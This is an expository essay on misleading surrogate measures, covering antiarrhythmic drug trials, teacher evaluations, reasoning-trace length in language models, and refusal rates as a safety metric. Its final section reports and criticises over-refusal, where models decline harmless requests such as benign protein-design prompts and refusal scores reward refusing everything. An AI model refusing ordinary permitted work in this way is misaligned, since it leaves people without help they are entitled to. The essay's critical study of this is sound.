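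In an earlier trial, described in *Outcome based subgroup analysis*, Cowley and colleagues gave lorcainide, a similar drug, to 48 patients and placebo to 47. At six weeks, 2 of 24 patients on the drug had severe irregular beats, compared with 13 of 34 on placebo. But nine patients on the drug had died, compared with one on placebo, and the recordings could include only survivors. If every death is counted as a case of severe irregular beats, the figures become 11 of 33 on the drug and 14 of 35 on placebo, and most of the apparent improvement disappears. Cowley and colleagues concluded that lorcainide was effective against irregular beats and that their study was not designed to measure survival.

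The number of people such drugs killed outside trials is uncertain. *Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities* (Yin, Liu and colleagues, 2016) repeats the journalist Thomas Moore's estimate of over 50,000 deaths from flecainide. At the excess death rate in CAST, that would require more than a million patients at similar risk. The CAST result also may not apply to everyone who takes the drug. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that doctors extended the result to people with different heart conditions without direct evidence.

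### Three routes to the surrogate paradox

Chen, Geng and Jia (2007) gave the surrogate paradox a formal definition in *Criteria for surrogate end points*. Let T be the treatment, S the indicator and Y the outcome, with higher values of S and Y better. The paradox occurs when, on average across patients,

effect of T on S > 0, effect of S on Y > 0, but effect of T on Y < 0.

The second inequality concerns what would happen if somebody changed S, a stronger requirement than a positive correlation between S and Y. Many writers use "surrogate paradox" more loosely and require only the correlation, and CAST qualifies in that sense. It is unknown whether CAST meets the strict definition, because nobody has established that removing extra heartbeats, by itself, prevents deaths.

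*Surrogate Measures and Consistent Surrogates* (VanderWeele, 2013) distinguishes three ways the paradox can arise. In the simplest, the treatment also affects the outcome by a path that bypasses the indicator. *On the Individual Surrogate Paradox* (Ma, Yin and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of chemotherapy, which can stop a tumour growing for six months but can also damage the heart and kidneys. Doctors may use the pause in tumour growth as an indicator of survival. In CAST, if suppressing extra beats had saved one patient in 100, the drugs would have had to kill 5.6 patients per 100 in some other way to produce a net excess of 4.6 deaths per 100.

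The second route is a confounder, a common cause of the indicator and the outcome. A badly scarred heart could produce both extra beats and sudden death, in which case the beats would predict death without causing it. This could explain why doctors expected a benefit that never came, but it does not explain the extra deaths, since removing a harmless sign should leave the death rate unchanged. A confounder can produce a reversal without another path only if improving the indicator itself does harm, as in the clickbait example, where free time hid the damage from extra clicks. Within CAST, patients on placebo who had more extra beats were not more likely to die. The association that had motivated treatment may therefore have been weak in this selected group, although with so few deaths on placebo, it could easily have gone undetected.

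In the third route, the treatment improves the indicator in some people, but the outcome depends on the indicator in different people. The outcome can then worsen even if the treatment has no second path to it and the indicator does no harm.

| Patients | Heartbeat without the drug | Heartbeat with the drug | Survive only if heartbeat is regular | Extra deaths from the drug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
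| 40 | Irregular | Regular | No | 0 |
| 10 | Regular | Irregular | Yes | 10 |
| 50 | Regular | Regular | No | 0 |

The drug removes irregular beats in 40 patients and causes them in 10, so the number with a regular heartbeat rises from 60 to 90. A regular heartbeat harms none of the patients, and 10 of them need one to survive. Those 10 are the patients in whom the drug causes irregular beats, so 10 more patients die.

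When the indicator is a simple yes or no and the treatment works only through it, the result follows from a short formula:

effect of T on Y = (average effect of T on S) × (average effect of S on Y) + covariance of the two effects across patients.

The product of the averages is 0.30 × 0.10 = 0.03, a small expected benefit. But the covariance is -0.13, because the drug worsens the indicator in the people whose survival depends on the indicator. The total is 0.03 - 0.13 = -0.10, or 10 more deaths per 100 patients. People who reason from the two averages leave out the covariance, much as people who trust a chain of positive correlations overlook how the links combine.

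Chen, Geng and Jia constructed a larger example of the same kind about antiarrhythmic drugs, using invented probabilities that Yin and colleagues reproduce. In 70% of patients, the drug raises the chance of a regular heartbeat from 2% to 99%, but this raises survival only from about 98% to 99%. In the other 30%, it lowers the chance of a regular heartbeat from 98% to 79%, and these patients survive only if their heartbeat is regular. Overall, the share of patients with a regular heartbeat rises by 62 percentage points, but deaths also rise, by 4.9 per 100 patients.

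The third route is unlikely to be the main explanation for the deaths in CAST. Ma and colleagues prove that if a treatment works only through a yes-or-no indicator, the share of people it harms cannot exceed the share whose indicator it worsens plus the share for whom a better indicator is harmful. If a regular heartbeat harms nobody, the drugs would have had to make heartbeats irregular in at least 4.6% of patients. But the researchers had admitted only patients whose extra beats a drug had suppressed. Some of that suppression may have been luck, because extra beats vary from day to day and the test phase had no placebo group, and a drug's effect can change over months. Even so, a path that bypasses the indicator fits better, because the drugs raised deaths not only from arrhythmia but also from other heart problems, mostly shock after a new heart attack, from 5 to 17. The investigators'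 later analysis did not explain the mechanism.

### Conditions that exclude the paradox

A treatment that improves the indicator will not harm the average outcome if three conditions hold. The first is that the average outcome never falls as the indicator rises. The second is that the treatment shifts the indicator's whole distribution upwards, so that at least as many people exceed any given threshold with the treatment as without it. Jiang and colleagues used these two conditions for a treatment that works only through the indicator. The third is that, among people with the same value of the indicator, those who had the treatment do no worse than those who did not. The revision course in the earlier example failed the second condition because it eliminated top grades.

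To see why the conditions suffice, write f(s, t) for the average outcome among people with indicator value s and treatment t, where t is 1 with treatment and 0 without. In a randomised trial, the treatment's effect on the average outcome splits into two parts:

- the average of f(S, 1) - f(S, 0) over the indicator values of treated people;
- the average of f(S, 0) over the values of treated people, minus its average over the values of untreated people.

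The third condition ensures that the first part is not negative. The first two conditions do the same for the second part, because the treatment moves people towards values of S where the outcome is at least as good.

In the example with 100 patients, the first condition holds among untreated patients, who all survive, and the second holds as well. The third fails because, among patients with an irregular heartbeat, all 40 without the drug survive and all 10 with the drug die. This difference arises because the drug changes which patients have an irregular heartbeat. It looks like a harmful effect that bypasses the heartbeat, but the example contains no such effect. A failed check can therefore be a sign of the paradox without showing which route produced it.

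Researchers can check the second condition in any randomised trial that records the indicator. Checking the other two also requires data on the outcome, and researchers who have those data don't need the conditions, because they can see directly whether the treatment did harm. Without those data, they have to assume that conditions confirmed in an earlier study still hold. VanderWeele's version is even harder to check, because it requires the conditions to hold within every group defined by the confounders, including confounders that nobody measured. The conditions are also stricter than necessary, so a treatment can violate one and still be beneficial.

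Yin and colleagues derived a test that needs less information. It applies when the indicator and the outcome are both yes-or-no and the treatment works only through the indicator. The test uses outcomes from untreated patients in an earlier study, the indicator in the new trial, and the size of the indicator's own effect on the outcome. One way to pass is for that effect to exceed the share of untreated patients who have both a good indicator and a good outcome, plus the share of treated patients whose indicator is still bad. If half the untreated patients have a regular heartbeat and survive, and 10% of treated patients have an irregular one, a regular heartbeat would have to save more than 60 lives per 100 patients, and few indicators have so large an effect. Yin and colleagues also show that when the data don't meet their full criterion, some possible population would fit the same data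 and contain the paradox, so more data of the same kind would not rule it out.

### When the relation changes in a new study

In *Resilience Measures for the Surrogate Paradox*, Hsiao, Tian and Parast (2025) examine how much the relation between indicator and outcome would have to change for a new trial to be misleading. They use one completed study that measured both and one new study that measured only the indicator. They estimate the curves that link indicator to outcome in the completed study, randomly change the shape of those curves hundreds of times, and apply each version to the indicator values in the new study. They then estimate the probability of the paradox as the share of versions in which the treatment does harm.

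The researchers applied the method to two trials comparing three-drug with two-drug treatment for HIV. The indicator was the change in CD4 cells, immune cells that the virus destroys, and the outcome was the change in the amount of virus in the blood. The estimated probability of the paradox was 1.4%. That figure depends on how far the curves are allowed to bend. The researchers had to choose this themselves because a single earlier study cannot show how much the relation varies between studies. By their formula for this kind of bending, deviations twice as large would raise the probability to roughly 14%. The amount of virus is itself an indicator of illness and death, and that link would need checking even if the result were reassuring.

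Several completed studies give a better idea of how much the relation varies. Hsiao and Parast (2026), in *A Functional-Class Meta-Analytic Framework for Quantifying Surrogate Resilience*, extended the method to multiple studies and applied it to schizophrenia trials. Hughes, Thiébaut and colleagues (2026), in *Meta-Analysis of High-Dimensional Surrogate Markers*, use a simpler quantity. They estimate the chance that a randomly chosen treated person does better than a randomly chosen untreated one, first on the indicator and then on the outcome, and take the difference between the two chances as the indicator's error. They recommend a prediction interval, which gives the likely range of that error in a new trial, as well as the usual confidence interval for its average.

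The confidence interval can be much narrower than the prediction interval. Suppose the average error across ten trials is zero, with a standard error of 0.04, but the true error varies between trials with a standard deviation of 0.10. The 95% confidence interval is ±0.09, while the prediction interval is ±0.24. If treated people did better on the indicator in 60% of pairs in a new trial, they might do better on the outcome in anywhere from 36% to 84% of pairs. Anything below 50% would mean harm, so an indicator with zero average error can still improve in a trial where the outcome worsens.

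*A Distributionally Robust Framework for Safe and Generalizable Utilization of Surrogate Markers* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) addresses a different uncertainty, which is whether the people whose indicator improves are those who benefit. The data never fully determine this, because no trial can observe the same person both with and without treatment. The method therefore scores the indicator by the worst case in a range of possibilities consistent with the data. The score falls towards zero when the data cannot rule out that indicator and outcome move in opposite directions. This guards against the third route, but only within the range considered. For a new population, the method assumes that only the mix of patients changes and that similar patients would respond in the same way. Liu and colleagues tested it on kidney function, using the change over 18 months to stand in for the change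 over two years. This is an easy case because both are readings of the same quantity.

### Instructors whose students do worse later

Teaching can raise marks in one course while leaving students less prepared for the next. Carrell and West (2010) studied this in *Does Professor Quality Matter?*, using records of more than 10,000 students at the US Air Force Academy. The academy randomly assigns students to instructors in required courses such as introductory calculus, so students cannot choose an easy instructor. All sections of a course have the same syllabus and examinations, and students must take the follow-on courses whatever their main subject.

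In mathematics, instructors whose students scored higher in the introductory course tended to produce lower scores in later mathematics, science and engineering courses. Students also gave higher ratings to instructors who raised scores in their own course. One calculus instructor ranked last for students' later results, but sixth on student ratings and seventh on scores in the course itself. Students of less experienced instructors without doctorates tended to do better at first and worse later.

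The effects on any one student are small. A calculus instructor one standard deviation above average raised current scores by about 0.05 standard deviations, enough to move a student from the 50th percentile to the 52nd. Instructors' effects on later courses varied by about the same amount. Across all subjects, ratings were a poor predictor of later achievement, a weaker finding than the reversal in mathematics.

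Unequal ability is an unlikely explanation. Random assignment should balance ability across instructors, and if some instructors had happened to get abler students, those students should have done better in both courses. Carrell and West suggest that less experienced instructors may stick closely to the examined material, while experienced ones teach the subject more broadly. Demanding instructors may also force students to develop study habits that help them later, whereas an easy start may encourage them to work less. Either explanation fits VanderWeele's first route, because the instructor affects later results in a way that the current score does not capture.

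*Fear and Loathing in the Classroom* (Insler, McQuoid, Rahman and Smith, 2021) better separates these explanations, using data from another institution that assigns students to instructors at random. Students in each introductory course received both a score on a common final examination, marked by committee, and a grade from their own instructor. Instructors who raised scores on the common examination also improved results in the next course, the opposite of the calculus finding. Those who gave generous grades made later results worse. Insler and colleagues argue that easy grades mislead students about how hard the subject is and how much work it needs. Their results count against teaching to the test as a general explanation, but do not rule it out in calculus at the Air Force Academy.

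The evidence on student ratings is more consistent than the evidence on common examination marks, where results from the two academies conflict. At Bocconi University in Italy, which also assigned students to classes at random, Braga, Paccagnella and Pellizzari (2014) found in *Evaluating Students' Evaluations of Professors* that teachers whose students did better in later courses received lower ratings. Ratings also varied with the weather, which suggests that they partly measure how pleasant a class felt. In *Evaluating Teaching in Higher Education*, Weinberg, Hashimoto and Fleisher (2009) found that ratings rose with current grades but had no relation to later learning after controlling for those grades. Ratings therefore seem to be a weak guide to lasting learning in some places and to run opposite to it in others.

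## Reasoning length as a sign of accuracy

The length of a language model's reasoning, like a student's rating of a course, is easy to record and can seem to indicate quality. Reasoning models write out their working, called a trace, before they answer. Each token of the trace takes one pass through the network, so the number of tokens is a fair measure of the computation spent on a question. More computation generally improved scores. *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?* (Feng, Kempe and colleagues, 2025) describes one popular method, which adds the word "wait" to a trace so that the model continues and rechecks its work. An answer with a longer trace therefore seemed more likely to be right than one with a shorter trace.

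Most comparisons of individual answers have since found the opposite. In *U-Space* (2026), the median trace for wrong answers was 1.33 to 4.79 times as long as the median for right answers across the four benchmarks. The lengths in the two groups overlap so much, though, that the length of a single trace is weak evidence of whether its answer is right.

### Hard questions produce long traces and wrong answers

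Question difficulty can confound the relationship between reasoning length and accuracy. If a model writes more on hard questions and also gets more of them wrong, its wrong answers will tend to have longer traces even if the extra writing causes no errors. On MATH, a collection of competition problems, *Between Underthinking and Overthinking* (2025) reports an average of more than 6,000 tokens for wrong answers and fewer than 3,000 for right ones. The paper does not establish whether the models wrote more because the questions were hard or whether the extra writing introduced errors.

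Pooling answers to different questions can even reverse the relation, as in this invented example with one easy and one hard question.

| Question | Trace | Answers | Correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Short | 80 | 72 | 90% |
| Easy | Long | 20 | 19 | 95% |
| Hard | Short | 20 | 6 | 30% |
| Hard | Long | 80 | 32 | 40% |
| Both | Short | 100 | 78 | 78% |
| Both | Long | 100 | 51 | 51% |

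Longer traces are more accurate on each question but much less accurate overall, because 80 of the 100 long traces come from the hard question. This is an example of Simpson's paradox, in which a relation that holds within every group reverses in the pooled data.

With equal numbers of answers to each question, the covariance splits exactly into two parts:

cov(length, correctness) = average covariance within questions + covariance of the questions' averages.

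If long traces and correct answers score 1, and short traces and wrong answers score 0, the covariance between length and accuracy is +0.012 within questions and -0.0795 between questions, for a total of -0.0675. Subtracting each question's average length and accuracy from the scores of its own answers removes the between-question part and leaves the within-question part.

Which correlation between length and accuracy matters depends on the use. Someone deciding which of a model's answers to check by hand needs the correlation across different questions, and a long trace is then a useful warning whatever its cause. Someone choosing the best of several answers to one question needs the correlation within questions. A developer deciding whether to make the model reason for longer needs to know the effect of doing so, which neither correlation provides.

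Difficulty here means difficulty for the particular model, which can differ from the work a problem inherently takes. In *Performative Thinking?*, Palod, Stechly and colleagues (2025) studied mazes, where they could measure that work exactly by counting the operations the search algorithm A* needed. They trained a small model from scratch on 500,000 mazes, each with a record of how A* had solved it. On new mazes from the same generator, the model found a valid route 80% of the time, and its reasoning traces were longer for mazes that took A* more operations. On mazes of another style, trace length had no relation to the number of operations. On grids without walls, about the easiest problem possible, the model solved only 5 of 100, and some traces ran to the limit of 32,000 tokens without reaching a solution.

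Palod and colleagues conclude that trace length reflects how far a problem is from the training data. Their model learned to imitate a search procedure. Commercial reasoning models also learn from rewards for right answers, so the result may not apply to them. But if unfamiliar problems cause both long traces and wrong answers, sorting questions by how hard people find them will not fully remove the confounding.

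### Token count in five bins

Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Think Deep, Not Just Long*, compared token count with accuracy in eight model variants. Six were OpenAI's open models GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B, each at low, medium and high effort. The other two were a smaller model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs and a Qwen3 model. The benchmarks were three competition mathematics sets (AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and HMMT 2025) and GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. The researchers drew 25 answers to each question, sorted them into five equal bins by token count, and correlated token count with accuracy across the bins.

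The correlation averaged -0.59 over the 32 combinations of model and benchmark. It was positive in three, all for GPT-OSS-120B at low effort, with values of 0.50, 0.68 and 0.87. Traces at that setting are short, so some answers may have been wrong because the model reasoned too little.

The correlation between length and accuracy looks much stronger across bin averages than across individual answers. Whether one answer is right depends mostly on things other than its length, and averaging over a bin cancels most of that variation. The 30 questions in AIME 2025 give 750 answers, or 150 in each of the five bins. Suppose accuracy in the bins is 64%, 62%, 60%, 58% and 56%. These five points lie on a straight line, so the correlation between bin number and average accuracy is -1. Across individual answers, the correlation between bin number and correctness is only -0.06.

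Five points can also correlate strongly by chance. If two quantities are unrelated, about one in twenty sets of five points will still show a correlation stronger than 0.88, positive or negative. Only 8 of the 32 values are that strong, though all 8 are negative. Chen and colleagues averaged over repeated runs, which makes this standard a little too strict. The better evidence is that 29 of the 32 values have the same sign, although the combinations share models and questions and so are not independent.

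A voting test in the same paper shows the practical difference more clearly. For each question, Chen and colleagues drew 48 answers and took a majority vote among the shorter half, then among the longer half. For GPT-OSS-120B at medium effort, whose binned correlations average -0.54, the shorter half beat the longer half by 0.1 to 4 percentage points, depending on the benchmark. A vote among all 48 answers beat both. For a small Qwen3 model, the shorter half won by 1.5 to 10.6 points. Question difficulty cannot explain these gaps, because both halves answer the same questions.

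Question difficulty may explain part of the binned correlations. Chen and colleagues cite the procedure of Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, who ranked the answers to each question separately and then averaged accuracy by rank. Chen and colleagues themselves mention only dividing the sampled answers into bins. If they pooled the questions, the bin with the longest answers would have been filled with hard questions.

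### Tokens that settle in the last layers

As a replacement for token count, Chen and colleagues propose the deep-thinking ratio. A language model is a stack of layers, 36 of them in GPT-OSS-120B, and each layer revises the output of the one below. The last layer's output determines a probability for every possible next token. The ratio measures how late in the stack that prediction takes shape:

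1. Convert the output of every earlier layer into probabilities in the same way, to see what the model would have predicted if it had stopped there.
2. Measure how far each of these predictions is from the final one, using the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical.
3. Find the first layer at which the distance is 0.5 or less. This is where the token settles.
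4. Count the tokens that settle in roughly the last 15% of layers (from layer 31 in GPT-OSS-120B), and divide by the total number of tokens.

The network's predictions for words such as "and" tend to settle in early layers, while its prediction for the number after an equals sign settles in late ones. Chen and colleagues reason that a token takes more effort if the network is still revising its prediction in the last layers.

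With the same five-bin method, the ratio's correlation with accuracy averages 0.687, compared with 0.594 for token count with its sign flipped so that shorter counts as better. The ratio's correlation is negative in 2 of the 32 combinations, at -0.19 and -0.66. Chen and colleagues dismiss the flipped count as "purely post hoc" because it only restates the finding that shorter answers were more accurate in these data. The objection is fair for GPT-OSS-120B at low effort, where the flipped count correlates negatively with accuracy on three of the four benchmarks.

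But that one setting also accounts for the ratio's entire advantage. Over the other 28 combinations, the average correlation is 0.75 for the flipped token count and 0.68 for the ratio. The ratio also depends on how distance is measured. Switching to the Kullback-Leibler divergence, another common distance measure, changes the ratio's correlation on AIME 2025 for GPT-OSS-120B at medium effort from 0.87 to -0.70.

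Length may also explain some of the ratio's success, because the ratio divides by token count. Chen and colleagues print two answers to the same AIME question. The wrong one has 27,724 tokens and a ratio of 13.9%, and the right one has 3,725 tokens and a ratio of 19.0%. The wrong answer therefore has about 3,850 late-settling tokens and the right one about 710, so if effort is measured by the number of such tokens, the wrong answer took more than five times as much.

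*Probability Is Not Enough* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) counts the tokens at which two models make very different predictions, and finds that accuracy falls almost steadily as the count rises. A longer trace has more places for two models to disagree, so this raw count, too, probably predicts accuracy partly because it tracks length.

Among answers from a single effort setting, accuracy usually rises with the ratio and falls with token count, but between settings both relationships reverse. When GPT-OSS-120B moves from low to high effort, it writes longer traces and answers more questions correctly, but the ratio falls. Chen and colleagues suggest that the model spreads its computation over more tokens and revises each one less, and they warn against comparing the ratio across models or settings.

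In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, Althoubi (2026) found another signal whose direction depends on the setting, the probability that a model assigns to its own answer. People often read this probability as confidence. In Qwen3-8B, a higher probability was associated with right answers when reasoning mode was off, but with wrong answers when it was on.

### Several answers to the same question

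Comparing several answers to the same question removes difficulty as an explanation. Feng and colleagues did this with ten reasoning models, using 300 competition mathematics questions and the 198 questions of GPQA-Diamond. They drew 16 traces per question, discarded questions that a model always got right or always got wrong, and subtracted each remaining question's averages from the values for its traces. Shorter traces were still more likely to be right in most models on both sets of questions. The relation was most consistent on the harder mathematics questions. On easier ones, longer traces from some DeepSeek models were sometimes more accurate.

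Other studies found the same pattern. *Rethinking Inference-Time Scaling* (2025) sorts the answers to each question by length and reports that the shorter ones are more accurate on the hardest level of MATH. *ShorterBetter* (2025) tested two small models on 150 mathematics problems and kept the problems that had both right and wrong answers among ten attempts. Wrong answers were longer than right answers to the same problem by an average of 5,541 tokens in one model and 5,910 in the other. Real traces therefore do not usually follow the pattern in the invented table. Difficulty probably strengthens the negative relation between length and accuracy, but the relation remains when answers to the same problem are compared.

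Attempts at the same question can still differ in temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its next token. Feng and colleagues drew the 16 traces at four temperatures for nine of the ten models. If a higher temperature makes traces both longer and less accurate, it accounts for part of the correlation.

They also tested a more specific measure than length, the share of steps in each trace that belonged to an abandoned approach. A language model divided the traces into steps and marked the abandoned ones. This share was significantly related to errors in all ten models on both sets of questions, which was not true of length. When the researchers drew 64 answers to each AIME 2025 question and kept the one with the smallest share, accuracy rose by roughly 5% to 13% over a random choice. Keeping the shortest trace also helped most models, but not GPT-OSS-120B.

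This selection test is weaker evidence of causation than Feng and colleagues claim, because it chooses among finished answers without changing them. A feature that only accompanies errors could pass the test as easily as one that causes them.

A signal that predicts accuracy well may still add little to a majority vote. Althoubi reports that on one benchmark, output length distinguished the right answer from the wrong one in 96.5% of pairs. Yet when he tried seven ways of weighting votes by signals of confidence, none significantly improved on a plain majority vote in any of 280 combinations of method, model and benchmark. One likely reason is that the pairs mix answers to different questions, and a signal that mainly separates easy questions from hard ones helps little in choosing among answers to the same question.

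### Accuracy by tenths of length

A single correlation describes the relation between length and accuracy well only if accuracy changes steadily with length. Zhai, Yan and colleagues (2026) examined the shape of this relation in *How Much Thinking is Enough?*, using 150 problems from MATH-500, a subset of MATH. They sampled three traces per problem from each of four models and sorted each model's 450 traces into tenths by length.

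| Model | Shortest tenth | Most accurate tenth | Ninth tenth | Longest tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 80.0% | 93.3% (third and fourth) | 62.2% | 44.4% |
| R1-Distill-7B | 84.4% | 91.1% (third) | 51.1% | 24.4% |
| QwQ-32B | 84.4% | 93.3% (fourth) | 66.7% | 73.3% |
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | 93.3% | 100.0% (second) | 68.9% | 84.4% |

Zhai and colleagues describe accuracy in the first two models as an inverted U that peaks at moderate length. The rise is uncertain because each tenth contains only 45 traces, so DeepSeek-R1's improvement from 80.0% to 93.3% amounts to six more right answers. The fall at longer lengths is much too large to be chance. Zhai and colleagues call Qwen3 essentially flat, although its accuracy drops from 100% to 68.9% before recovering in the longest tenth.

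Their explanation is that QwQ and Qwen3 write long traces for all problems, so a long trace from them is not unusual, whereas DeepSeek-R1 and the small model derived from it write that much mainly when they have difficulty solving a problem. Problem difficulty also affects the results because the tenths mix different problems. Separate curves for the five difficulty levels of MATH-500 show the same contrast between models, but each level still contains easier and harder problems.

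A length limit may also explain part of the steep falls. The researchers capped traces at 8,192 tokens, and a trace that reached the cap before giving an answer would presumably have counted as wrong. In the two models with the steep falls, the longest tenth of traces averages 4,525 and 4,727 words. Mathematical text often takes nearly two tokens per word, so many of those traces may have stopped at the cap. The cap evidently did not apply to all of Qwen3's output, since its longest tenth averages 8,898 words, too many to fit in 8,192 tokens.

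### Whether extra length causes errors

Feng and colleagues came closest to a causal test by editing traces. They took 240 traces in which DeepSeek-R1 or GPT-OSS-120B had reached a wrong answer, cut each one off just after an abandoned branch, and had the model continue from that point eight times. They repeated this with the branch deleted, and again with the branch replaced by a short summary. The table gives the share of continuations that reached the right answer.

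| Model and branch | Branch kept | Branch deleted | Branch summarised |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, first failed branch | 20.9% | 29.4% | 28.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1, last failed branch | 9.7% | 23.8% | 22.6% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, first failed branch | 28.1% | 36.4% | 29.5% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, last failed branch | 16.5% | 27.3% | 25.2% |

Deleting the branch raised accuracy by 8 to 14 percentage points. Both versions share the question and all the reasoning before the branch, so this is good evidence that the failed attempt itself made a right answer less likely. In three of the four rows, replacing the branch with a summary gave most of the benefit of deleting it. In those rows, the harm seems to come mainly from the full text of the attempt, since the summary also describes what the model had tried.

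The experiment does not show that length itself does harm, because the researchers did not delete equally long passages of sound reasoning for comparison. They also edited only traces that had ended in a wrong answer, where failed branches are likely to be unusually misleading. In a successful trace, a failed branch may have helped by ruling out a bad approach.

Zhai and colleagues made the opposite selection, cutting short only traces that had ended in a right answer. They stopped each trace after its first step, then after its second, and so on, and made the model answer immediately each time. On average, the models could do without the last 61% to 93% of the steps, depending on the model and benchmark. In one 86-step trace, the model had established everything it needed in step 1 and spent the rest deriving the same result again. Long stretches of a trace can evidently be unnecessary without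 making the final answer wrong. Zhai and colleagues attribute the extra steps to training that rewards right answers regardless of length, which gives a model no incentive to stop.

Gema and colleagues compared reasoning traces that happened to be long with traces that were long because the researchers had asked for more reasoning. In one task, the model has to count two objects, such as an apple and an orange, in a prompt padded with irrelevant mathematics. Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from nearly 100% to between 85% and 90% as its traces grew longer in both conditions, so the extra reasoning seems to have caused errors in that model. With five irrelevant passages in the prompt, DeepSeek-R1's accuracy was 70% for its shortest traces and 30% for its longest when the researchers didn't request longer reasoning. When they did request it, accuracy showed no such drop, which suggests that DeepSeek-R1's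 longer traces were associated with errors but didn't cause them.

OpenAI's o3 became more accurate when asked to reason for longer about questions padded with irrelevant computer code. Without such a request, its accuracy did not rise steadily with the length of its reasoning traces, and when the questions contained several pieces of code, the longest traces were less accurate than medium-length ones. Asking for more reasoning also changes the prompt, so none of these results completely isolates the effect of length. Gema and colleagues had to design tasks on which longer reasoning lowers accuracy, because accuracy on standard arithmetic benchmarks stayed high as traces grew.

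Long reasoning therefore seems mainly to accompany errors rather than cause them. Hard or unfamiliar questions lead to both longer traces and more wrong answers, and so do failed attempts. Extra reasoning can cause errors when a prompt contains distracting material, but GPT-OSS-120B answers more questions correctly at the effort settings that make it write more. A developer who made that model write less because of the -0.59 correlation would probably lower its accuracy.

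## Refusal rate as a measure of safety

A language model's refusal rate is the share of requests it declines to answer. Refusals, like reasoning tokens, are easy to count, and safety evaluations often treat a high refusal rate as a good sign. This is partly reasonable, since a model that helps with every harmful request is not safe.

The share of harmful requests that a model refuses does not show how often it also refuses harmless ones. A model that refuses everything, including a request for a cake recipe, gets the highest possible score. Researchers use the term over-refusal for refusing a request that the model should have answered. Because over-refusal does not lower the score, a developer can raise the score by making the model refuse more requests of every kind. Some evaluations report one refusal rate for a mixture of harmful and harmless requests, which is worse in one respect, because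 every over-refusal then raises the score.

### Counting both errors

*XSTEST* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) describes a model that refuses every prompt as "perfectly harmless but also completely useless". It includes 250 safe prompts, such as a question about where to buy a can of coke, that resemble unsafe ones. Meta's Llama 2 fully refused 38% of them with its original system prompt (the standing instructions that a developer places before a conversation) and 14% without it. The paper also includes 200 unsafe prompts as contrasts, because a model that answers everything would get a perfect score on the safe ones. One of Mistral's models refused almost none of the safe prompts but complied with even the most unsafe ones.

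A later test, OR-Bench, extended the idea to 80,000 prompts and 32 models. *When does chain-of-thought improve safety?* (2026) reports that OR-Bench found a correlation of 0.878 between refusal of harmful prompts and over-refusal. Models with a high h therefore usually had a high o.

Youden's J, a statistic from medical testing, combines the two rates:

J = h - o.

The measure runs from -1 to +1, and a perfect model scores +1. A model scores 0 if it refuses everything, refuses nothing, or refuses 30% of requests at random.

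Whether h is a reversed measure of J depends on how much each rate varies between models. If r is the correlation between h and o, then

cov(h, J) = var(h) - cov(h, o) = sd(h) × [sd(h) - r sd(o)],

where sd is the standard deviation. The covariance is negative when r sd(o) is larger than sd(h). At a correlation of 0.878, over-refusal needs to vary only about 1.14 times as much as refusal of harmful requests. This is most likely among strict models, which all refuse nearly every harmful request and so differ little in h.

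*When does chain-of-thought improve safety?* reports that OpenAI's o4-mini refused 96% of harmful prompts and GPT-4.1 Mini refused 90%. By that measure o4-mini looks safer, but it also refused 49% of harmless prompts. Its J, the difference between the two refusal rates, was therefore 0.47, compared with 0.83 for GPT-4.1 Mini. Among 17 models, o4-mini ranked third by refusal rate on harmful prompts and sixteenth by J.

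The paper's description of the rankings as reversed is too strong for the whole set. The rank correlation calculated from the two published rankings is +0.14, and they agree on 56% of pairs, so refusal of harmful prompts was a weak guide to J. The harmless prompts came from OR-Bench, whose designers chose them to provoke refusals, so o4-mini presumably refuses far fewer than 49% of harmless requests in ordinary use.

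### One task at three levels of risk

A fairer comparison uses harmful and harmless requests that differ in little except their risk. Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026), in *RefusalBench*, did this for computational protein design in May 2026. They wrote 141 prompts in 47 matched triples. Each triple sets roughly the same task for three targets:

- a benign target, which is a human protein with no known security concern;
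- a borderline target, from an organism that needs high containment or that the World Health Organization lists as a priority;
- a dual-use target, which is a toxin or comes from an organism under the strictest controls.

"Dual-use" knowledge could be used for medicine or for a weapon. The three requests in one triple are for proteins that bind to a human receptor, a protein from the tuberculosis bacterium, and a bacterial toxin, in that order.

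Nineteen models each answered every prompt five times, giving 235 replies per model at each level. Three other language models classified the replies. The published refusal rates include both flat refusals and replies that deflect the request or answer a different one. Weidener and colleagues also tested each model five times on 15 control prompts, which openly ask for help making something more harmful and mention no medical or defensive purpose. They expected a well-behaved model to refuse at least 95% of these.

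To calculate J, they treat the dual-use prompts as harmful and the benign ones as harmless. For Kimi K2.6, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, the difference is 95.3 - 91.5 = 3.8 percentage points, or a J of 0.038. For xAI's Grok 4.20, it is 81.7 - 3.0 = 78.7 points, or a J of 0.787. The table gives the seven models that refused most and three others.

| Model | Overall refusal | Benign | Dual-use | Control | J |
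|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 94.6% | 91.5% | 95.3% | 100% | 0.038 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.9% | 76.6% | 100% | 100% | 0.234 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 75.0% | 33.3% | 100% | 100% | 0.667 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 75.0% | 32.9% | 100% | 100% | 0.671 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 74.6% | 32.3% | 100% | 100% | 0.677 |
| GPT-5.5 | 65.8% | 57.9% | 87.7% | 100% | 0.298 |
| Grok 4.20 | 46.3% | 3.0% | 81.7% | 100% | 0.787 |
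| GPT-5.4 Mini | 20.7% | 4.3% | 42.1% | 10.7% | 0.379 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7.8% | 3.8% | 17.0% | 96.0% | 0.132 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.4% | 1.3% | 0.004 |

Kimi K2.6 refused more than any other model but hardly distinguished between benign and dual-use targets. Grok 4.20 ranked seventh in overall refusal rate and had the highest J.

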